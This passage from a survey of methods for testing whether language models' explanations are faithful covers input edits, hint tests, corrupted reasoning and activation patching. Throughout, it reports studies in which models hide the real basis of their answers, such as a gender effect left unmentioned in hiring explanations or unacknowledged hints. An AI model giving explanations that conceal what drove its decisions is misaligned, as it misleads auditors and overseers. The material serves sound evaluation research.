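ECQA has the most faithful rationales by the original test, but by CCT they give almost no information about which words mattered, because they are long and repeat much of the question. Writing the rationale before the label lowered CCT on e-SNLI and raised it on ComVE for all three models, so neither order is clearly better.

Siegel and colleagues also reply to Parcalabescu and Frank, who count such tests as measures of self-consistency. They argue that if an edit shifts the label probabilities, the experimenter has learned that the model's reasoning depends on the edited words. They add that looking inside a model does not guarantee accuracy. One method for detecting what a model "knows" from its internal activity later turned out to pick up unrelated features in many cases.

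### Scale and verbosity

The same group extended this work to 75 models from 13 families in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025). They made 20,000 insertions per dataset, after a language model had filtered out the less natural ones. They also tried phi-CCT, a simpler version that needs no probabilities because it correlates mentions with whether the top label changed. Phi-CCT explained 92% of the variance in CCT across their experiments, while the original counterfactual test explained only 9%. In practice, then, penalizing irrelevant mentions matters far more than measuring the exact size of each effect.

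Correlation has its own bias, which comes from how rarely random words matter. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the label of Qwen2.5-72B. Let TPR be the share of label-changing words that the rationale mentions, FPR the share of other words that it mentions, and k the ratio of label-changing to other insertions. Then

phi-CCT = √k · (TPR − FPR) / √[ (k·TPR + FPR) · (k·(1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR) ]

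Suppose a model's concise rationales mention 40% of the inserted words that change its label and 5% of those that don't, while its longer rationales mention 80% and 30%. If half of all insertions change the label, the longer rationales score higher, 0.50 against 0.42. If only 1.4% do, the concise rationales score higher, 0.18 against 0.13, even though the model mentions each kind of word at the same rate as before. Qwen2.5-72B likewise scored higher on both CCT and phi-CCT when the prompt asked for concise rationales.

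To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues proposed F-AUROC. They ask a model for rationales of different lengths and plot TPR against FPR for each length. They then add the two corners that a model could reach by mentioning everything or nothing. The score is the area under the outer boundary of all these points. It ranges from 0.5, when mentions are unrelated to importance, to 1. The two lengths in the example above would give 0.79.

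Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores, and all the metrics rose with task accuracy. Instruction tuning had no such clear effect. Tuned and untuned models differed largely because of rationale length, since the untuned models imitated human examples.

Even a large model can change its label after an edit without mentioning the edit in its rationale. Qwen2.5-72B first gave "An older man is outdoors" a 99.8% probability of being neutral, explaining that a man sweeping the ground might be inside a building. After the word "greyish" was added before a mention of a building in the premise, the model gave "entailment" a 93.8% probability and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Both rationales cited the sweeping to support different labels, and the second didn't mention "greyish".

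The trend with size also has an explanation that doesn't involve self-knowledge. On ordinary common-sense questions, a more accurate model probably relies on the same facts a person would cite, so its rationales could be faithful because they are plausible. Siegel and colleagues raise this possibility and warn that it may not hold when people would disapprove of the model's real reasons.

Their tests share other limits with the original. They insert only single adjectives and adverbs, and they count a rationale as mentioning the new word even if it calls the word irrelevant. If the input already contains a sufficient reason for the label, adding a second one changes little, even if the model now uses both.

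### From single words to concepts

Editing a single word can't test many of the things people want explained. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 responses. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

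Matton and colleagues compare two quantities for each concept in a question, such as the applicants' genders or ages. The causal effect (CE) is the average change in the model's answers when an edit alters or removes the concept:

CE(x, C) = average over edits x′ of KL( P(y | x′) ‖ P(y | x) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence on the answer. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts. The score is high only if the explanations cite influential concepts more often than unimportant ones, so citing every concept doesn't raise it.

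GPT-4o lists the concepts, writes the edited questions and judges which concepts each explanation cites. Every version of a question gets 50 responses from the model under study. Since 50 responses give a noisy estimate of small changes, the researchers fit one statistical model to the whole dataset:

ln[ P(y) / P(y_b) ] = α_y + β_y · I,  β_y ~ N(0, σ_K)

Here y_b is a reference answer, and I is 1 for the edited question and 0 for the original. The coefficient β_y measures how far the edit shifts the odds of answer y. All concepts in a category K, such as social identity, share the spread σ_K. Under the model, strong effects of identity on some answers therefore make large effects of identity more likely elsewhere, but don't indicate which answers those effects favor.

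Most questions have fewer than ten concepts, too few to estimate a correlation reliably. Matton and colleagues therefore rescale CE and EE within each question to have the same spread, so that the slope of a regression line equals the correlation. They estimate the slopes for all questions together and use the average slope as the dataset's score.

### A medical question

One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, is alert and oriented at the hospital, and refuses fluids and meals. The model must pick the best long-term treatment for her anorexia. The faithfulness scores were −0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.13 for GPT-4o and −0.27 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows five of the nine concepts for Claude.

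| Concept | CE | EE |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| View of her own weight | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Eating disorder | 0.04 | 1.00 |

When the edited question omits that the patient is alert and oriented, Claude's preferred answer changes from cognitive-behavioral therapy to in-patient psychiatric care. This may be sound medical judgment, but none of its explanations mention her mental status. They always mention her vital signs, which affect its answer much less.

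This omission is more informative than the three scores. The scores' 90% credible intervals all include zero (under the statistical model, each interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value). For both GPT models, no concept has an effect above 0.04, so their scores are based on differences that hardly matter. Claude's score depends heavily on one concept, mental status. A plain correlation of its rounded values is about −0.33 when that concept is included and 0.2 when it is excluded.

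The low effect of the eating disorder is also suspicious. Removing the statement that the patient is anorexic leaves her refusal of meals and her belief that she is fat, and a model can easily infer the disorder from these. Claude may well have relied on the diagnosis, as its explanations indicate, and still get a lower score for mentioning it. Matton and colleagues suggest editing several related concepts together, which could address this.

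### Scores for whole datasets

Matton and colleagues scored 30 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and 30 from BBQ, a test of social bias. Their version of BBQ comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence about each person that a model could use to justify a biased choice. The scores, with 90% credible intervals, are:

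| Model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 0.81 on BBQ. On the five BBQ questions with a clear correct answer, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude all averaged 0.95, so the method gives high scores where faithful explanations are likely.

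The older and smaller models scored highest, which seems to conflict with the trend Siegel and colleagues found. The intervals overlap too much to establish a ranking, but if the difference is real, the tasks could explain it. The true reason for an answer to a common-sense question is usually acceptable to state, while many BBQ questions can lead a model to use a reason that it would not state.

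Models with the same score can also behave differently. One question describes a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asks who is generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that they couldn't tell. But without the information about wealth, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o often picked the man asking for help. Their explanations for the original question had cited the ambiguity of the situation and left out the effect of wealth. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, and found it more pronounced in GPT-4o. GPT-3.5's explanations more often concealed social bias, which is arguably worse, even though GPT-3.5 scored higher.

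GPT-4o made some mistakes when editing the questions, which adds some uncertainty. The researchers checked samples of 50 edited questions from each dataset and found mistakes in 6% of the BBQ sample and 10% of the MedQA sample.

### Hints and reasoning models

Hint-insertion tests also began with Turpin and colleagues' study, which showed that a model can go along with an answer suggested by the user while its step-by-step explanation gives other reasons. Later tests add a hint to a question, keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. A hint gives the model an answer but no good argument for it, so a faithful rationale that admits to following the hint tends to sound less plausible than one that gives other reasons.

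Recent results vary widely for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The two models that Jia and colleagues tested in 2026 differed by 35 percentage points in how often they acknowledged a hint's influence. Even the better model left out the hint's role in about one in ten switched answers. Neither rate gives much evidence of how often the models acknowledge influences that researchers didn't plant.

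Some switches happen by chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions with and without a hint. It switches to the hinted option 200 times and to one of the two other options 50 times. If chance switches are equally likely to land on each option, about 25 of the 200 switches had nothing to do with the hint. If the rationale acknowledges the hint in 105 of the 200 cases, the raw acknowledgment rate is 52.5%, but the rate among the 175 switches the hint caused is 60%, assuming the model never acknowledges a hint that had no effect.

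That assumption needs its own check, because a model that attributed every answer to the hint would score 100%, just as copying the input passes the counterfactual test. Experimenters can detect this by also counting acknowledgments when the hint made no difference. The risk is greater when training teaches a model to mention hints, as in Hase and Potts. Their simulator gives some protection, since a false admission should lead it to predict a change that doesn't happen. But the training barely improved the simulator's predictions for changes other than planted cues, so learning to admit hints did little to make the model's reasoning more informative about other influences.

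Experimenters can also vary details that occur naturally. Siegel and colleagues describe a study of eight recent models that compared their decisions on pairs of job, loan and university applications. The study found effects of gender, race and religion that the models' explanations left out, as well as less expected effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing.

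## Changing the rationale or its internal representation and watching the label

Editing the input can change both the label and the rationale, so it can't show whether the rationale itself affected the label. To test that, an experimenter keeps the input x fixed, replaces the rationale r with an altered version r′, and compares the model's label probabilities:

effect of the rationale = distance between p(y | x, r) and p(y | x, r′)

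Suppose a model writes "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" and then answers "have fun". The experimenter changes the end of the sentence to "indicates a stomach ache" and lets the model answer again. If the answer becomes "indigestion", the label depends on the text of the rationale. If it stays "have fun", the model may be answering from the question alone.

This test applies only when the rationale comes before the label, since a rationale written afterwards cannot have influenced the label. The two may still share a cause, like the internal signal behind both outputs in the kneading example. To test for this, the experimenter has to change that signal and see whether both outputs change.

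### Truncated and corrupted reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) applied this approach to step-by-step reasoning. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) describes the three kinds of edit as truncation, paraphrase and mistake insertion. Truncation tests whether the model would give the same answer before its reasoning is complete. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so it should not change the answer. Inserting a mistake tests whether the answer changes to match the error.

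An unchanged answer is ambiguous. A model might work through the written steps of an arithmetic problem but also be able to estimate the result directly. Removing the steps would then leave the answer unchanged, even if the model normally uses them.

Even a paraphrase of the rationale can change the answer, so the effect of inserting mistakes should be compared with the effect of paraphrasing. If inserted mistakes change 40% of answers and paraphrases change 15%, only the 25-point difference is evidence that the content matters. The experimenter should also check whether the new answer is the one the mistaken step leads to. A change to some other answer may just mean that the edit disrupted the model's processing.

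Newer work also looks for the point at which a model's answer becomes fixed internally. Pan and Pan cite *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), which found an average alignment of 61.9% between this internal commitment and the model's written reasoning.

### Consistent steps that the answer ignores

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied the effect of editing a step in a setting where they controlled all the training data. They trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after division by 97. A training example looks like this:

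2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The first expression is the prompt, the second is the reasoning step, and the last number is the answer.

They define faithfulness in two ways. Under the consistency-based definition, reasoning is faithful if the model writes the correct step and the correct answer for every prompt. Under the intervention-based definition, the answer must also follow the written step when an experimenter replaces it with one that doesn't fit the prompt. Changing 18 to 30 in the example separates three ways of answering:

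| Way of answering | Original step, 18 − 19 | Edited step, 30 − 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, using only the written step | 96 | 11 |
| Skip-step, using only the prompt | 96 | 96 |
| Mixed, using both | 96 | Close to a random guess |

All three give the same answer when the step is correct, so training on error-free data would reward them equally. The networks nevertheless learned to use the written step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward simple rules, since using the written step takes one operation and working from the prompt alone takes two. When they added another operation to the prompt, the networks kept using the written steps at higher error rates.

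The researchers deliberately introduced those errors by replacing a number in the prompt with probability ε₁ and the first number of the reasoning step with probability ε₂, while keeping the original answer. With ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.1, the prompt or the step is wrong in about 11% of examples, and the prompt is still right in about 91% of those. A network can therefore reduce its loss by ignoring the written step. During training, the network moved from stepwise answering through the mixed mode to skip-step answering. It remained stepwise when the two probabilities were reversed, and remained mixed when both were 0.1.

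For each level of prompt noise, Wang and colleagues found a threshold for noise in the reasoning step. Below it, the networks rarely reached a correct answer after writing a wrong step, and replacing the step with a random one usually changed the answer. Above it, two signs of unfaithfulness increased sharply: correct answers after wrong steps, and answers that stayed the same when the step was replaced.

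The consistency measure could detect the problem because the researchers sampled each step in proportion to its probability, and a network trained on noisy steps will sometimes write a wrong one. If the network always wrote its most likely step, it would presumably write correct steps followed by correct answers. It would then look faithful by the first definition even if its answers did not depend on the steps, and only an intervention would reveal that they didn't.

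### Edits that produce unnatural text

The mixed mode also shows how a corruption test can mislead. When the edited step contradicts the prompt, the network spreads its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers, so its top answer usually changes. A test that only counts changed answers would count this as strong reliance on the rationale, even though the change comes from the contradiction and the network does not follow the edited step.

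Larger models might also correct an inserted mistake, or treat a sentence that breaks off halfway as a sign that something is wrong. These reactions to odd text are hard to separate from ordinary use of the rationale. The shuffled explanations in NILE were less odd as sentences, but most were about a different subject from the pair they accompanied.

One remedy is to sample several rationales from the model for the same question and swap in one that led to a different answer. The replacement is then text the model could plausibly have written. It will differ from the original in many ways, though, so the swap shows whether the rationale affects the answer but not which part does.

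### Reading the label from the rationale's hidden states

As a network processes a rationale, it computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) asked in *Decodable but Not Faithful* whether these states contain the label and whether changing them changes the label. They call the label a claim because an external program, such as a proof checker, determines the correct one.

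Their simplest task is synthetic. Each example belongs to one of eight categories, which determines the correct claim, and contains a rationale built from a template. The network learns to generate text in a fixed order, with the rationale before the claim. Its training loss has three parts:

L = L_LM + λ_claim · L_claim + λ_cons · L_cons

L_LM measures errors in predicting the next token, and L_claim measures errors in the claim where the experiment supervises it separately. The consistency loss, L_cons, is the new part. It measures the errors of a linear classifier that predicts the correct claim from the average of the rationale's hidden states. Reducing this loss pushes the network to store the claim in those states.

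In the harder version of the task, templates for different categories share about half of their token positions:

| Training | Correct claims generated | Correct claims from the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No consistency loss (baseline) | 100% | 4.69% |
| Consistency loss on the rationale | 100% | 100% |
| Consistency loss on the whole sequence | 81.25% | 100% |

As a control, Ananthula and Kumarappan paired rationales with random claims. This reduced the accuracy of the consistency-trained classifiers to about 10%, near the one-in-eight chance level. In an easier version of the task, training the classifier on the claim's own hidden states gave only 43% accuracy, so accuracy depends on which tokens the hidden states come from.

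The baseline's score of 4.69% is weaker evidence than it appears for Ananthula and Kumarappan's interpretation that its rationale states lacked the information. The baseline got only 6 of 128 predictions right, when random guessing would average 16. Without the consistency loss, the classifier has no training signal, so it could easily score this low because it never learned to interpret the states. A fair comparison would fit a new classifier to the baseline's states after training, but the paper doesn't describe doing this.

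### Patching the hidden states

Activation patching tests for influence directly. In a separate run with 64 pairs of examples, Ananthula and Kumarappan took two sequences from different categories, A and B. They ran the network on A and saved the hidden states at the rationale's tokens. They then ran it on B, replaced the states at the same positions with those saved from A, and checked which claim the network produced. The network has two layers, and these are the results of patching after the first:

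| Training | Claim matches A, the source of the patch | Claim matches B, the text being processed |
|---|---|---|
| No consistency loss (baseline) | 31% | 69% |
| Consistency loss on the rationale | 89% | 11% |
| Consistency loss on the whole sequence | 75% | 25% |
| Consistency loss on earlier tokens | 73% | 25% |

The consistency loss made these states more influential. In the last row, one of the 64 patches produced a claim that matched neither sequence, perhaps because the combined states were unlike anything in training. Patching after the second layer never changed the claim, because no layer remained to carry the information to the position that outputs the claim.

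The same limitation affects the baseline's 31%. The position that outputs the claim can already draw on the rationale in the first layer, before the patch takes place. If the network took all the information it used from the rationale in that layer, the patch would not change the claim even if the claim depended entirely on the rationale, so 31% could understate the rationale's influence.

Patching also changes more than the rationale's words. Each token's hidden state can include information from everything before it, so the states at the rationale's positions may contain facts about the input that the rationale doesn't mention. If the label changes after patching, the cause may be those facts rather than the rationale's text.

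Swapping the rationale's text would be a more direct test, but the baseline results seem to conflict. In the larger run that used the same training set-up as the patching experiment, none of the baseline's generated claims followed the swap. In the overlapping-template run, the paper lists 100% for what appears to be the same measure. The 4.69% and 31% figures come from these two set-ups, so they may describe baselines that behaved quite differently.

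A synthetic task can show what is possible, because the researchers know exactly what determines each correct claim and can change the loss while keeping everything else the same. Their results show that training can alter how much a claim depends on the rationale's hidden states without improving the claim's accuracy. The results can't show how common either kind of dependence is in large language models. Choosing among eight categories from a template also involves no argument that a model could follow or ignore.

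### Decodable information in more realistic tasks

Ananthula and Kumarappan also fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,000 short mathematical proofs, which the proof checker Lean had accepted or rejected. With the consistency loss on the rationale, the classifier identified Lean's verdict from the rationale's states in every test case, but the verdicts GPT-2 generated were right only 64% of the time. GPT-2 often didn't use the information in those states when it generated a verdict.

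Patching these states had a large effect on the classifier, as expected from its training. The effect on GPT-2's own verdict was less specific. Patching the rationale shifted that verdict by 9.8 more units than patching random tokens did, but the corresponding figure was 10.7 in a control model whose consistency loss applied to the wrong tokens.

In a third experiment, a network described computer code and made claims about it, such as how its running time grows with the size of the input. The classifier predicted 98.6% of the claims correctly from the explanation's hidden states. When it received only the network's word probabilities, its accuracy fell to 55.0%, about the same as a control trained on random labels (56.2%), so most of the information was not in the wording.

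The generated explanations were fluent but wrong. Given a sorting function, GPT-2 produced the correct claims but then described a program that adds up a list. Increasing the weight of the consistency loss from 1 to 10,000 didn't help, partly because the loss had already fallen almost to zero during the first pass through the data.

Ananthula and Kumarappan acknowledge that they trained the network on code paired with mismatched explanations, so it partly learned this behavior from the data. The experiment shows that the consistency loss failed to correct bad training text, but it gives little evidence about what would happen with explanations that matched the code.

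### Removing a shared cause

Internal interventions can also test explanations that have no influence on the label. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that recognizes emotions in photographs of faces. It first estimates which facial muscle movements are present, giving each a number between 0 and 1. One part of the system uses these numbers to choose an emotion, and a small language model uses them to write an explanation that names the movements.

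Huynh and colleagues set the number for one movement to zero and checked whether the explanation stopped mentioning it. They chose movements that a separate causal graph links to the emotion. A language model trained to name the active movements stopped naming the zeroed one only 6% of the time. They attribute this to the model relying on which movements usually occur together and which usually go with each emotion. The explanation could therefore fit the emotion without reflecting the numbers for the movements.

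They then tied the wording to the numbers. If z_k is the number for movement k, the system adds the following to the score of the token that names it:

β · min(z_k − ½, 0)

Nothing changes while z_k is at least ½. Setting z_k to zero lowers the token's score by β/2, which makes the model very unlikely to name the movement. Explanations now dropped the removed movement in 62% of cases. The remaining cases may include explanations that never named the movement and so couldn't drop it.

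This link is more reliable than the one ordinary training produced, but the rule enforces only part of what a faithful explanation needs. It discourages the model from naming absent movements but does not make it name the important ones. When the researchers removed a movement that the graph marks as irrelevant, the explanation kept its relevant movements only 64% of the time.

The test also relies on the graph to define what counts as a cause. In a related experiment on recognizing pain, removing a movement that the graph marks as a cause shifted the pain score in the expected direction in only 59% of cases. To show that the label and explanation share a cause, an experimenter would need to check both outputs after the same intervention.

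### Feeding an edited explanation back to the model

An explanation written after the label can still serve as input to a new run. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) use this in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, which compares explanations by people, by the model itself and by other models. To score a model's own explanation, they make small edits so that it supports a different answer, then give the model the original question and the edited explanation in a separate session. If the model switches to the new answer, they count the explanation as faithful.

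This shows that the explanation can influence an answer, but not that it influenced the original one. A model that follows whatever is in its prompt would pass every time, just as it would follow a planted hint. The test would also fail a model that detects the error in the edited explanation, even if its original explanation was accurate.

Another complication is that Dhaini and colleagues used questions the model had first answered wrongly and had it write new explanations for the correct answers. The score can therefore apply to an explanation of an answer the model did not originally choose.

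They also scored the explanations with a second metric, which averages three checks and counts the top quarter of explanations in each dataset as faithful. The two metrics gave conflicting verdicts on about half of the explanations. If the metrics were unrelated and a share q passed the editing test, the expected rate of conflict would be

0.25 · (1 − q) + 0.75 · q = 0.25 + 0.5q

This is exactly half when q is 0.5. If 90% passed the editing test, at least 65% of the verdicts would have to conflict, however closely the two rankings agreed. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from passing only a quarter of explanations on the second metric.

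### Scoring only the correct answers

Some studies apply these tests only to questions that the model first answered correctly. This seems sensible, since it is hard to say what an edit should do to reasoning that was already wrong. But Pan and Pan show that it can change the result. Let C be 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the model responds appropriately to the edit and 0 otherwise. The gap between the score for correct answers and the score for all answers is

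Δ = E[AC] / E[C] − E[A] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

where E is an average over all questions and Cov is the covariance. The gap is zero only if responding to the edit is uncorrelated with answering correctly.

Pan and Pan measured it on arithmetic problems with several linked steps. They changed an intermediate value in the problem, and a program calculated the new correct answer. They edited the task, then, and left the model's own rationale alone, but the same selection problem arises for edited rationales. For the model GLM-5.3, their percentages imply roughly these counts:

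| Original answer | Problems | Correct after the edit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 515 | 299 | 58.1% |
| Wrong | 485 | 208 | 42.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 507 | 50.7% |

Scoring only the correct answers raises the result by 7.4 points. The gaps for three other models were 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though the confidence intervals for the two smallest gaps include zero. Counting missing responses as failures widened the gaps, but all four remained positive when those responses were excluded.

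Problem difficulty explains some of this. Problems with fewer operations were easier to solve both before and after an edit, and differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap. Pan and Pan do not explain the rest. General arithmetic skill probably contributes, because a model counts as responding to an edit only if it solves the edited problem.

The bias can also go the other way. Suppose half of a model's answers depend on its written reasoning and are correct 60% of the time, while the other half come from a shortcut and are correct 90% of the time. Editing the reasoning affects only the first half. The score for all answers is 50%, but among correct answers it is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45), or 40%. Restricting the test to correct answers would make the model look less dependent on its reasoning than it is.

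Pan and Pan recommend scoring every case where the response to the edit can be measured. If an edited rationale points to a particular answer, the experimenter can, even without knowing whether the original answer was correct, check whether the model switches to the new one.

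## What weak or strong association implies for trusting an explanation

A failed association test should change a reader's trust in an explanation more than a passed one. A rationale can't be faithful unless it is associated with the label, so a sound finding of weak association is evidence against the rationale describing how the model made its decision. Strong association leaves that question open, because a rationale can be associated with the label without being faithful.

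Some made-up rates show how large the difference can be. Suppose that half of a model's explanations are faithful, that faithful explanations pass a test 95% of the time, and that unfaithful ones pass it 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

P(faithful | pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.61

P(faithful | fail) = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.11

A pass raises the reader's belief from 50% to 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%.

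Three passes would make an explanation 80% likely to be faithful if unfaithful explanations passed each test independently, but the results usually aren't independent. The rationale about kneading dough raises simulatability because it fits its label, and it would do well on a likelihood test for the same reason, so the second pass adds very little evidence. A single demanding test provides more. If unfaithful explanations passed it only 10% of the time, one pass would make an explanation 90% likely to be faithful.

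A failure is also weaker evidence of unfaithfulness when faithful explanations often fail. If they passed only half the time, and unfaithful ones 30% of the time, a failure would lower the belief that an explanation is faithful only to 42%. This is a concern for several tests. For example, CC-SHAP penalizes a truthful statement that the color of the swing didn't matter, and REV gives low scores to good rationales when the label is already easy to predict.

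Jacovi and Goldberg give another reason why faithfulness is easier to disprove than to prove. Some tests are based on the assumption that a model reasons similarly about two similar inputs if and only if it makes similar decisions about them. Under that assumption, a single pair with similar decisions but different explanations is evidence against the method that produced them. Evidence for the method would require checking a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them.

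### Degrees of faithfulness

The calculation above sorts explanations into faithful and unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg reject this yes-or-no standard because they think no method can meet it, and they suggest two ways to grade faithfulness. One is by model and task, since a method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. The other is by region of the input space, down to single inputs, so that people could rely on a method for some kinds of cases even if it fails on others. They leave open how to define "faithful enough".

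In the results of Matton and colleagues, three models' explanations scored much higher on the few social bias questions with a clear correct answer than on the whole set. Someone who knew only the overall score would trust the explanations too little on the clear questions and too much on the ambiguous ones.

A model can get a high grade even if its explanations fail in the cases that matter most. Suppose that 95 of 100 explanations of loan decisions are faithful, and the other five all conceal that the applicant's gender affected the decision. The average is high, but a bias audit needs to find those five.

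### Which uses survive weak association

People use rationales for different purposes, and weak association doesn't rule out all of them.

| Use of the rationale | What it requires | If association is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the model | The rationale reflects what produced the label | The use fails |
| Argument to check on its merits | The reasons are true and support the label | The use can survive |
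| Signal of whether the label is right | Rationales differ between right and wrong labels | The use can survive, but needs its own test |

People who debug models, audit them for bias or oversee their decisions use the rationale as evidence about the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a developer who uses the explanation of a wrong prediction to find the misleading feature behind it. If the explanation is unfaithful, the developer may correct the wrong thing. An unfaithful explanation could also mislead a clinician who checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence.

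A rationale can be a sound argument for the model's label even when the two are only weakly associated in the mechanism that produced them. "A man cannot knead dough while he sleeps" is a good reason to answer "contradiction", even if the model relied only on the word "sleeping". If the association is weak in the outputs, however, the rationale may support a different label from the one the model chose. A sound argument is also little help in predicting how the model will decide the next case.

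A rationale can be a useful signal without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imagined system that highlights random content words in the input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the highlights look more sensible when the answer is right, yet they never show what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject users' performance as a measure of faithfulness. For a similar reason, the finding that models' explanations help observers predict their behavior doesn't establish that the explanations describe that behavior accurately.

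Real rationales may not provide this signal, since right and wrong answers had similar scores when Chen and colleagues applied REV to step-by-step reasoning.

### Accuracy, consistency and agreement

Readers who can't test an explanation might trust it because the model is usually right, repeats its answer when asked again, or agrees with other models. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, compared these signs with a measure of faithfulness, using six models and 150 medical licensing questions. Each model answered a question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again:

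causal faithfulness score = (cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) / (all cited concepts)

The mean score was 0.233, or slightly more than one concept in five. It was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398). The score's rank correlation with answer consistency, the share of ten runs that gave the same answer, was −0.466. Bolla and colleagues conclude that a model may give a stable answer because it relies on the same shortcut each time.

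Chance could produce much of this pattern. Suppose none of the concepts a model cites affect its answer, and the model chooses randomly between two answers, giving one with probability p. Two runs then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is about 0.10 when p is 0.95 and 0.42 when p is 0.70. The less consistent model would get the higher faithfulness score without using any of the concepts it cites. Wrong answers may also score higher for this reason, if models are less sure of them. Bolla and colleagues don't subtract the answer changes that would occur if they asked the same question twice.

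Their own worked example raises this concern. A newborn has a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini predicts low parathyroid hormone. The answer changed when the researchers removed the heart defect, "DiGeorge syndrome" or "hypoparathyroidism", but not when they removed the facial features or the mother's substance use, so the score is 3/5. But DiGeorge syndrome is the model's own diagnosis, and the printed case doesn't mention it. Hypoparathyroidism appears only through the answer option the model chose, which means the same thing. It is hard to see what the researchers could have removed from the case in either test.

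The score can also be too low. A textbook case often contains several signs of the same disease, so a model can still reach the diagnosis after one is removed. A model that used every sign could therefore score zero. This may be why scores were lowest on easy questions. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that remaining clues can distort the result.

Across all 15 pairs of models, the two models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time on average, but the overlap between the concepts they cited was only 0.088. The overlap is the number of shared concepts divided by the number of distinct concepts across the two lists. If two models each cite five concepts and share one, the overlap is 1/9, or 0.11, so the typical pair shared less than one.

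The overlap of 0.088 between different models' lists doesn't show that the models reason differently, because a single model's lists also barely overlap across repeated runs of the same question. That overlap ranged from 0.027 for GLM-4.7 to 0.143 for GPT-4o-mini. Presumably the comparison counts different phrases for the same concept as different concepts. The full reasoning texts were much more alike from run to run, with an average similarity between 0.66 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical. The practical advice is still sound, because agreement between two models doesn't show whether they reached the answer by the same shortcut or by different ones.

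### Uncertainty about the answer

Liu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness by hidden dependence on earlier reasoning steps. Across models and datasets, they found a rank correlation of 0.330 to 0.796 between unfaithfulness at the answer and the model's uncertainty about that answer. Uncertain answers therefore looked less faithful, which seems to be the opposite of the pattern in the clinical study.

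The two measures respond to uncertainty in opposite ways. In the clinical study, an unstable answer is more likely to change after any edit, which raises the faithfulness score. In the measure by Liu and colleagues, if the steps that support the answer already make it nearly certain, the undisclosed steps can add almost no information, so unfaithfulness is close to zero. Part of each correlation may therefore come from how the researchers defined their scores.

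Liu and colleagues have separate evidence that their measure detects hidden influence. They gave a model its own earlier answer, said that an expert considered it correct, and told the model not to mention this. For Qwen3-30B, unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one mathematics dataset and from 2.9% to 6.2% on another.

But uncertainty is a poor guide to the reasoning as a whole. For the same model, uncertainty had a correlation of between 0.04 and 0.15 with the unfaithfulness of the complete response. Correctness was no better. Responses with wrong answers tended to be slightly less faithful than those with right ones on the two mathematics datasets, but slightly more faithful on questions that need several facts. A reader could treat high uncertainty as a reason to look more closely at the final step, but low uncertainty doesn't justify trusting the rationale.

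### Explanations by models that judge other models' work

Developers often use language models to grade the output of other models, and the judge's explanation is supposed to let people check the grade. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Tapwal, Kumar and Maple tested whether irrelevant labels affect such judges. In most of their experiments, a judge compared two summaries that one language model had written as paraphrases of each other. The researchers kept the summaries the same but changed the labels attributing each one to a language model or an older method. A judge that relied on the text alone would give the same verdict and much the same explanation every time.

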